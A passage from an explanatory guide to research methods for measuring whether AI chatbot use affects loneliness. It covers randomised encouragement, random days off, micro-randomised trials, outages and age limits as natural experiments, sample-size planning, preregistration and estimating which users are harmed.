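| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Lower after the longer break |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 2 weeks | Lower only with the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
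| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and kind of conversation | 28 days | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 4 weeks | No significant effect of warmth on social health |

The trials that found harm were among the larger ones, and they compared more AI use with less. Two of the null results come from trials that compared one way of using a chatbot with another. Together, the trials suggest that a small average increase in loneliness is more likely than a large increase or a clear benefit.

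### Relief tonight and nothing gained next month

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that companion chatbots do reduce loneliness, which seems to contradict this. In one experiment, a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*. A chatbot designed to be useless had no effect. In another study, people had such a conversation every day for a week and reported how lonely they felt, and the relief continued. A summary by the business school Sasin, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, adds that the relief was temporary without longer use.

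A rating just after a conversation can show a benefit that a questionnaire at the end of the month does not, and both can be accurate. Suppose each evening session lowers Ruth's loneliness by 10 points and the relief halves every two hours. By the following afternoon, 18 hours later, only about 0.02 points of relief are left. She could feel better after every session for a month, and a questionnaire answered the afternoon after the last one would show almost no gain.

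Now suppose each session also raises her usual loneliness by 0.05 points, perhaps because she rings a friend slightly less often. The nightly relief lowers her average loneliness over 24 hours by about 1.2 points. After 24 sessions, the rise in her usual level cancels that relief (24 × 0.05 = 1.2), and from then on she is lonelier on average than if she had never started. Her ratings just before and after each session would not reveal this, because they would still show a drop of 10 points every time.

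The relief may also shrink with repeated sessions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. Warmer models left them in a better mood than colder ones by an average of 2.5 points out of 100, but mood after talking to the warmer models fell by 0.12 points with each session. In Li's trial, the chatbot improved mood but may not have reduced loneliness, since someone can feel calmer after telling Sam about a bad day and still be lonely.

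A paired study could measure both the relief and the slower change in the same people by collecting ratings soon after sessions and over many weeks. But it would need a separate randomisation to test each effect. Randomising evenings can show how a session affects people by bedtime, but researchers have to randomise people to find out how a habit affects them over two months.

### Random encouragement and its arithmetic

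Researchers can't easily force people to use a chatbot, but they can randomly encourage some of them. They might ask half the participants to spend ten minutes each evening talking to it about their day, then compare the two halves. Fréget and colleagues' request was this kind of encouragement. Chat logs let researchers measure how much the encouragement changed people's use.

Let Z be 1 for people who receive the encouragement and 0 for those who don't. Suppose it adds 10 minutes of use a day and raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations. If it affects loneliness only through use, the effect of one minute is

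(average loneliness when Z = 1 − average when Z = 0) ÷ (average minutes when Z = 1 − average when Z = 0) = 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01.

Economists call Z an instrumental variable. It works because chance decides who gets the encouragement, so Z is unrelated to shyness, quarrels and everything else that makes people lonely. Ruth may still chat more on bad evenings, but bad evenings are equally common in both halves, so they don't bias the comparison.

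The exclusion restriction is the condition that encouragement affects loneliness only through chatbot use, and it could easily fail here. A daily message asking Ruth to talk about her feelings may remind her that she has nobody else to tell. The table shows what happens if the message itself changes loneliness while the total effect stays at 0.1.

| Effect of the message itself | Left for 10 minutes of use | True effect per minute |
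|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

The formula gives 0.01 in every row. In the last row, the chatbot helps, but the researcher concludes that it harms. Weak encouragement makes the error larger, because the error is the message's direct effect divided by the extra minutes of chatting it causes. A direct effect of 0.04 adds 0.004 per minute to the estimate when people chat for 10 more minutes, but 0.02 when they chat for only two more.

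Researchers could message a third group equally often, asking them to spend ten minutes writing about their day. If this group's loneliness rises too, reflection or the daily request is probably part of the cause. Researchers could also look at people who already talked to a chatbot every night before the study. Encouragement should hardly change their use, so if the encouragement makes them lonelier anyway, it is probably affecting loneliness in some way other than by changing chatbot use.

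Errors in measuring use bias the estimated effect. Suppose participants spend 10 extra minutes on the service whose logs they share and another 10 on one whose logs they don't, and the outcome changes by 0.1. The true effect is 0.005 per minute, but an estimate from the shared logs would be 0.01. Relying on self-reports instead of logs may make the estimate too small. If people report 15 extra days of conversation but had only 10, the estimated effect per day will be a third too small. The number of minutes also depends on the rule for grouping messages into sessions, so it may be better to report the effect per evening with a session as well as per minute.

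The estimate describes only people who chat more because they were encouraged to, provided that the encouragement doesn't make anyone chat less. People who ignore it, or who would have chatted just as long without it, contribute nothing to the difference in minutes. The people whose use changes may be mildly curious and have plenty of friends, while the public worry is about those who need no encouragement. Multiplying 0.01 by 60 to conclude that an hour a day adds 0.6 standard deviations would also be unjustified, because the experiment only compared amounts of use about 10 minutes apart.

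The 0.1 effect of the encouragement itself doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction. Researchers should report it first, along with the change in use, and treat the per-minute figure as an interpretation. Because the largest trial found that encouraging people to chat made them lonelier, there is also an ethical case for encouraging less use instead.

### Random days off

Asking people to stay off the chatbot on randomly chosen evenings reaches the heavy users whom encouragement misses. It also repairs the comparison that failed for Ben, who always used the chatbot for longer on bad days. If a coin toss decides between 30 and 40 minutes, all four kinds of day occur:

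| | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bad day | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average, if half the days are bad | 4.5 | 4 |

The difference is −0.5 points for 10 extra minutes, or −0.05 points a minute, which is correct. The researcher doesn't need to know which days were bad.

Taking a day off from the chatbot is a bigger change than using it for ten minutes less, and people won't always comply. Suppose participants use the chatbot on 80% of ordinary evenings and 20% of evenings off, and their loneliness averages 1.8 points higher on the ordinary evenings. Under the same assumptions as before, an evening with the chatbot raises loneliness by 1.8 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points. Dropping the evenings when people broke the rule would be a mistake, because that is probably when they most wanted to talk.

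Participants should learn about a day off from the chatbot too late to have that evening's conversation earlier in the day. They may still postpone it to the next evening, which would then no longer be an ordinary one. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a day off predicts longer sessions the next day. If it does, they could randomise blocks of three or four days and give less weight to the first day of each block, though longer blocks also give participants more time to become irritated at having to stop.

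The prompts should arrive at the same times on both kinds of evening and include a question about other chatbots. Participants should always be able to override a day off without losing payment, so that someone who relies on a chatbot during a crisis doesn't have to choose between using it and following the protocol.

### Changing a small thing many times

In a micro-randomised trial, researchers repeatedly randomise a small change for the same person. For instance, each time Ruth starts a session, the software might decide at random whether the chatbot suggests ringing a friend. Researchers then compare her next loneliness rating after sessions with and without the suggestion. With 200 people and 30 sessions each, they would have 6,000 random decisions. They need a research chat interface or some other way to change the chatbot's replies, so exported logs alone aren't enough.

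The software chooses the kind of session after Ruth has opened the chatbot, so her reasons for opening it can't differ systematically between the two kinds. Researchers could use the same method to compare sympathetic replies with practical ones, or to vary the chatbot's warmth from session to session. Kirk and colleagues kept each person on one version for the whole month, which suits studying slow effects like attachment. Switching versions would be better for studying effects that fade by morning, but a chatbot that seemed to be a different character every night would be confusing.

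The chance of receiving a suggestion doesn't have to be 50%, but researchers must record it. Suppose the software makes the suggestion in 20% of sessions that begin with a distressed message and 50% of those that begin with a calm one, because sending an upset person away seems tactless. Loneliness afterwards averages 60 in distressed sessions and 30 in calm ones, whether or not the software makes the suggestion.

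| | Suggestion | No suggestion | Loneliness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed sessions | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Calm sessions | 50 | 50 | 30 |

A simple average gives 38.6 after a suggestion and 48.5 without one, so a suggestion that has no effect appears to lower loneliness by about 10 points. To correct this, researchers weight each session by one divided by the probability that it would get what it got, either a suggestion or none. Each distressed session counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 with a suggestion and 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 without one, while every calm session counts as 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Both averages are then 45.

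Missing ratings can bring the bias back. If the suggestion annoys lonely people and they stop answering prompts, those who still answer will look less lonely after it. Researchers should compare the share of prompts answered after each kind of session. They should also exclude any session with signs of suicidal thoughts from the randomisation, and have the software show crisis information in every such session.

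A micro-randomised trial measures the effect of a chatbot's suggestion rather than the effect of using the chatbot. For example, it could show that people feel less lonely when the chatbot mentions their friends, but not whether they would have been better off without a chatbot that evening.

### Outages, retired models and age limits

Sometimes a company changes people's access to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to how any one of them feels. The simplest example is an outage. If the service fails for three hours on a Tuesday evening, people lose access whether or not they have quarrelled with someone.

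If researchers are already collecting self-reports when a chatbot has an outage, they could compare the affected users with people who use a different service. Suppose the affected users' loneliness score is usually 30 and rises to 34 during the outage, while the other group's score rises from 29 to 31 because of bad weather. The estimated effect of losing access is (34 − 30) − (31 − 29) = 2 points. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the outage. Data from earlier evenings can show whether the two groups' scores usually rise and fall together.

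An outage still doesn't isolate the effect of losing a chatbot's company. A student may feel miserable because they can't finish an essay, so researchers should separately examine people who normally use the service to talk about themselves. Some users will also switch to another chatbot within minutes. If a football final took place the same evening and one service had more football fans, researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two events, however many people took part. Several outages at different times would make the result more convincing.

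The effects of retiring a model are harder to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many users complained. Kirk and colleagues mention circumstantial reports of distress when companion services fail or change. An initial rise in loneliness after such a change could mean that the old model had been helping people or that it had made them dependent. Following people for several months would help to tell these apart. Distress that fades and leaves people less lonely than before would suggest dependence, while a lasting rise in loneliness would suggest that they had lost something useful.

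Age limits also let researchers compare people just below and just above the cutoff. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months is much like someone aged 18 years and one month, so a gap in loneliness between them that appears only after the rule could be an effect of losing access. Researchers would need to measure the gap before the rule as well, because turning 18 often means leaving school or home. They would also need to know who lost access, since teenagers can lie about their age or move to another app. The comparison would only estimate the effect on people close to 18, not on 13-year-olds.

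When no outside event is available, researchers can compare people who start using a chatbot with similar people who don't. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this with Reddit posts. They matched users of companion chatbots with other Reddit users who had seemed about as likely to start using one, then compared how the two groups' posts changed. After people began using companions, their posts expressed more emotion and grief, but also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

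Matching on earlier posts accounts for differences that were already visible, such as a long history of writing about depression, but not for whatever made someone download a companion app that week. A person whose partner has just died may write more about grief and loneliness and also start talking to a chatbot. If this happened often, it could explain the increase in grief-related language. People also choose what to post, and may find it easier to admit to loneliness in a forum where others are describing theirs. People choose when to start using a companion, so they may start because of a bereavement, whereas the timing of an outage or random assignment would be unrelated to it.

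## Planning the sample size and fixing the analysis in advance

A study in which 200 people each answer 80 prompts collects 16,000 ratings, but it may still be too small to detect an effect on loneliness, because its precision also depends on how differently people respond to chatbots and how much each person's use varies from day to day.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, derives a formula that gives the standard error of an average within-person slope:

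standard error = √(t²/N + s²/(N × T × v))

N is the number of people and T is the number of prompts each answers. People's true slopes may differ, because chatbot use may make some people lonelier and others less lonely, and t is the standard deviation of those slopes. s² is the variance in a person's loneliness that their use doesn't explain, and v is the variance of their use around their own usual level.

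Suppose t is 0.10 and both s² and v are 1. With 200 people and 80 answers each, the standard error is

√(0.01/200 + 1/16,000) = 0.011.

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or 0.03. If a person's loneliness typically varies by 20 points on a 100-point scale, this is a 0.6-point change in loneliness for each standard deviation of extra use.

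| People whose use varies | Answered prompts each | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 400 | 80 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.024 | 0.066 |

Doubling the number of people helps more than doubling the prompts because it shrinks both terms in the formula. More prompts shrink only the second term, so with 200 people the formula's result can't fall below about 0.020, however many prompts each person receives.

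Recruiting people costs money, though, and *Cost-Effective ESM Studies* notes that methods for choosing sample sizes rarely take costs into account. Snijders gives a rule for the best number of prompts per person, which in this notation is

√((cost per person ÷ cost per prompt) × s²/(v × t²)).

If recruiting someone and paying for their chat log costs $60, and each answer costs $1, the best number of answers per person is √(60 × 100), or about 77, whatever the total budget.

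The formula assumes that successive ratings are independent after accounting for use, but a bad mood often lasts until the next rating. If both the residuals and the amounts of use correlate at 0.4 from one rating to the next, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.030 to about 0.033. *Selection of the Number of Participants in Intensive Longitudinal Studies* (Lafit, Adolf and colleagues, 2021) provides an app that accounts for this by simulating many datasets with a known effect and counting how often the planned analysis finds it. *Enabling analytical power calculations for multilevel models with autocorrelated errors* has since derived formulas for the same problem.

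Nobody knows t, s² and v before the study begins. Cole, Abitante and colleagues recommend calculating power with the highest and lowest plausible values of such quantities. With 200 people and 80 answers, the smallest detectable effect is 0.024 if t is 0.05, but 0.050 if t is 0.20 and use varies half as much as expected. Researchers should also allow for wrong content labels, which roughly halved the apparent effect of personal conversations in the earlier example. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

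Studies with only a few surveys per person need large samples. *Analytical Wald Power for Lagged Coefficients in the Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel* (Cao, 2026) gives an example in which 400 people and four surveys provide only a 45% chance of detecting a cross-lagged effect of 0.08. By the same calculation, an 80% chance would take about 920 people. With a total of 1,200 completed surveys in this example, surveying 300 people four times gives a 36% chance, while surveying 400 people three times gives 23%, because three surveys contain only two steps from one survey to the next. Folk and Dunn could easily have missed an effect of this size in their four surveys, because most of their participants weren't using chatbots socially.

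### Recruiting heavy users and weighting back

If only 40 of the 200 participants use chatbots often enough for their use to vary, the smallest detectable effect is 0.066, more than twice what the researchers planned for. A random sample of the public would contain many people whose use hardly varies, so researchers need to recruit heavy users deliberately. Randomly assigning days with and without the chatbot also helps, because it increases the variation in use.

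Suppose heavy users are 10% of all chatbot users but half of the sample, and the slope is 0.10 for them and 0.02 for light users. A simple average of the two groups gives 0.06. To estimate the average for all chatbot users, researchers should weight each group by its share of the population:

0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.028

The population shares should come from a representative survey. Snijders warns that unequal chances of selection are much harder to handle in a multilevel model than in estimating a simple average, so it is safer to estimate each group's slope separately and then combine the slopes. Weighting can't correct for differences between heavy users who donate their logs and those who refuse.

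Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 heavy users, the smallest detectable effect in that group is 0.042. If light users' use varies only a tenth as much, the smallest detectable effect is 0.10 for 100 light users and 0.09 for the weighted average. Oversampling heavy users therefore lets researchers learn a good deal about them but little about the average user. The public worries mostly about heavy users, so their slope should probably be the main result.

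### Choosing an effect that matters

Anvari and Lakens point out that trivial differences can be statistically significant in very large samples. They recommend choosing the smallest effect of interest beforehand, so that a study can show that any effect is too small to matter. Winbush and colleagues considered some of the statistically significant results in their large smartphone study clinically unimportant.

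The smallest effect that matters may differ from both the smallest effect a study can detect and a conventional benchmark. In the plan for their French trial, Fréget and colleagues call 0.10 standard deviations a common benchmark in survey experiments, but that number isn't based on asking lonely people what difference they would notice.

At some prompts, researchers could have the app ask participants whether they feel lonelier, less lonely or about the same as at the previous prompt. If ratings typically rise by 5 points when people answer "a little lonelier", few people would probably notice a momentary effect well below 5 points. A lasting rise in someone's usual loneliness needs a lower threshold, because even a small rise affects them every day. Johannes and colleagues prefer to set thresholds in the scale's original units, which are easier to argue about than standard deviations.

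### Telling a real null from an uninformative one

A non-significant result can mean that the effect is negligible or that the study was too small to detect it. An equivalence test can distinguish between the two. Researchers choose a range of effects too small to matter, then check whether the effect's 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the range.

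Suppose the researchers decide that a difference of less than 1 point in loneliness per standard deviation of use is too small to matter. If loneliness has a standard deviation of 20 points, the range of standardized effects too small to matter is −0.05 to 0.05.

| People whose use varies | Estimate | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | −0.002 to 0.032 | Any effect is too small to matter |
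| 40 | 0.015 | −0.024 to 0.054 | Uninformative |
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.013 to 0.047 | Probably an association, but too small to matter |
| 200 | 0.080 | 0.063 to 0.097 | Large enough to matter |

The studies in the first two rows have the same nonsignificant estimate, but only the larger study rules out an effect that matters. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial is a real example of an uninformative null result, because even if its estimate were exactly zero, the interval would extend about 0.26 standard deviations on each side.

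Researchers should plan for this test too. If the true effect is zero, a study needs a threshold of about 2.9 standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing. That threshold is 0.031 with 200 people and 0.069 with 40.

An equivalence test deals only with chance, so a very precise zero could still be a real benefit hidden by bad days.

### Fixing the choices before seeing the ratings

A few reasonable options at each step soon multiply into hundreds of analyses:

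| Choice | Defensible options | Number | Analyses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session rule | New session after a gap of 10, 30 or 60 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Content labels | Role-play counts as personal conversation, or doesn't | 2 | 6 |
| Lag | Rating within 2 hours, within 6 hours, or the next day | 3 | 18 |
| Covariates | Earlier loneliness only; plus time and weekday; plus bad events; plus sleep | 4 | 72 |
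| Exclusions | Nobody; careless answers; people who answered under half the prompts | 3 | 216 |
| Main outcome | Loneliness or low mood | 2 | 432 |

Even if chatbot use were unrelated to every outcome, about 22 of the 432 analyses would be significant on average (5%).

Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the ratings. *Making the Black Box Transparent* argues that experience-sampling studies leave researchers even more such choices than most other research does, and it offers a template for preregistering these studies.

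Donated logs make it harder to fix the analysis in advance, because many of the conversations exist before the study begins and researchers need to look at some of them to write a sensible session rule. They can do this safely if a colleague withholds the ratings until the plan is public. They can also test their code on data from a few pilot participants, or on real logs matched with other people's ratings. The plan should also cover foreseeable problems, such as the company replacing its model halfway through the study.

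To handle several outcomes, the plan by Fréget and colleagues groups them into three families: well-being, relationships, and actual social contact, measured for example by meals eaten alone. Within each family, the researchers correct for multiple tests with the Romano–Wolf method, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how large the most extreme results would be by chance. The plan also names five characteristics that might change the effect, including loneliness at the start and working from home. Testing all five on five well-being outcomes makes at least 25 tests, and the plan doesn't describe a correction for them, so a group could easily appear vulnerable by chance.

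### Reporting a specification curve

Preregistration identifies the main analysis, but readers also need to know whether another reasonable analysis would have changed the answer. A specification curve can show this if every analysis in it addresses the same question. Orben and Przybylski's critics objected to averages that combined different questions. An effect on loneliness within two hours and an effect on mood the next day should therefore go on separate curves. Three lags and two outcomes make six curves, each with 72 analyses.

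Researchers should plot the 72 estimates from smallest to largest, mark the preregistered one, and show below each estimate which choices produced it. A short table can then show which choices matter. These results are invented:

| Analyses | Number | Median slope |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 0.03 |
| 10-minute session rule | 24 | 0.03 |
| 60-minute session rule | 24 | 0.03 |
| Earlier loneliness as the only covariate | 18 | 0.06 |
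| All covariates, including bad events | 18 | 0.01 |

Here the session rule makes no difference, but most of the association disappears after adjusting for bad events, which suggests that bad days explain much of it. Judging the result by how many analyses in the curve support it would be misleading, because half of them ignore bad events and all of them would share the bias from anything the study didn't measure.

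To test whether chance could produce the whole curve, researchers can shift each person's chat log by a random number of weeks, so that it no longer matches their ratings, and rerun all 72 analyses. They can repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the median is at least as far from zero as the median from the unshifted data.

### Estimating who is harmed and who is helped

The average slope could be small even if chatbots harm some people considerably. Johannes and colleagues show how to estimate the share of people with large slopes from the average and standard deviation of the true slopes. In their example, which uses data from Beyens and colleagues, the average slope was 0.06 points of happiness for every five minutes of looking at social media, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so about 95% of adolescents should have slopes between −0.41 and 0.53. About 22% would differ from the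 average by more than 0.3 points, a cutoff that Johannes and colleagues call arbitrary. Almost nobody would have a slope as large as one point in either direction. They give this share as 0.00007%, but a normal distribution gives about 0.007%, so they seem to have added a percent sign to a proportion.

It is tempting to estimate a slope for each participant and count the worrying ones. With 80 answers, though, one person's slope has a standard error of about 0.11, as large as the true differences in the example. A better estimate moves each slope towards the average, a method called shrinkage:

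shrunken slope = average + w × (person's own slope − average), where w = t² ÷ (t² + s²/(T × v))

Here w is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0125), or 0.44. If the average is 0.03 and Ruth's own slope is 0.30, her shrunken slope is 0.15. That estimate is still uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction, so the researchers can't be confident that she is harmed much more than average.

Shrunken slopes are better guesses about individuals, but counting those above a cutoff gives the wrong number of people harmed because they vary less than the true slopes. The table shows the share of people who would appear to have a slope above 0.10 when the average is 0.03.

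| Method | True spread 0.10 | No true differences |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people's own slopes | 32% | 27% |
| Counting shrunken slopes | 15% | 0% |
| Using the average and the true spread | 24% | 0% |

Only the last method is right in both cases, but it assumes that true slopes follow a normal distribution. If chatbots seriously harm 3% of people and don't affect anyone else, a normal distribution will describe the slopes badly. Researchers should also report the uncertainty in the estimated spread of slopes.

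As a further check, researchers can estimate each person's slope from alternate weeks and see whether it predicts their slope in the remaining weeks. With 40 answers in each half, the two sets should correlate at about 0.29 if the true spread is 0.10, and at about zero if people don't differ. A correlation shows that the differences aren't just noise, but they may not be differences in the chatbot's effect. For example, someone who opens the chatbot only after quarrels will seem harmed by it in both halves.

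The same approach works for finding vulnerable groups. Johannes and colleagues warn that testing many characteristics will produce false positives. Researchers could look for promising characteristics in half of the participants, then test only those characteristics in the other half.

Advising one person takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.10 in Ruth alone, researchers would need about 780 answers, or five months of data at five answers a day. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) uses an exercise study to illustrate that taking more measurements from each person makes the estimates for individuals much more accurate, but hardly reduces the number of participants needed to estimate the average effect.

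### A checklist for judging a finished study

| Question to ask | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Did the logs cover every chatbot that participants used? | Evenings on another service count as evenings without a chatbot |
| Did the researchers compare people who donated logs with people who refused? | The results describe only unusually willing donors |
| Did people rate their feelings at comparable times without a chatbot session? | Upset that would have faded anyway looks like relief from the chatbot |
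| Did the outcome come from people's answers instead of their chats? | The same sentence counts as both chatbot use and loneliness |
| Did humans check conversations that the classifier hadn't flagged? | The classifier misses the loneliest conversations |
| Did people answer as many prompts around sessions as at other times? | The worst evenings are missing |
| Did the researchers separate differences between people from changes within a person? | Lonely people's heavier use looks like an effect of the chatbot |
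| Did they ask about quarrels and other bad events, and when these happened? | Bad days cause both the chatting and the loneliness |
| Did they run the analysis backwards in time? | Today's use "predicts" yesterday's loneliness just as well |
| How many participants' use actually varied? | A study of 200 people is really a study of 40 |
| Does the interval around a null result exclude effects that matter? | The study was too small to find anything |
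| Did the researchers publish their plan before seeing the ratings, and follow it? | They selected one striking result from hundreds |
| Did they test differences between people on held-out data? | Noise looks like a harmed group and a helped group |
| If they randomised something, does the headline result compare the randomised groups? | An ordinary correlation passes for the result of a trial |
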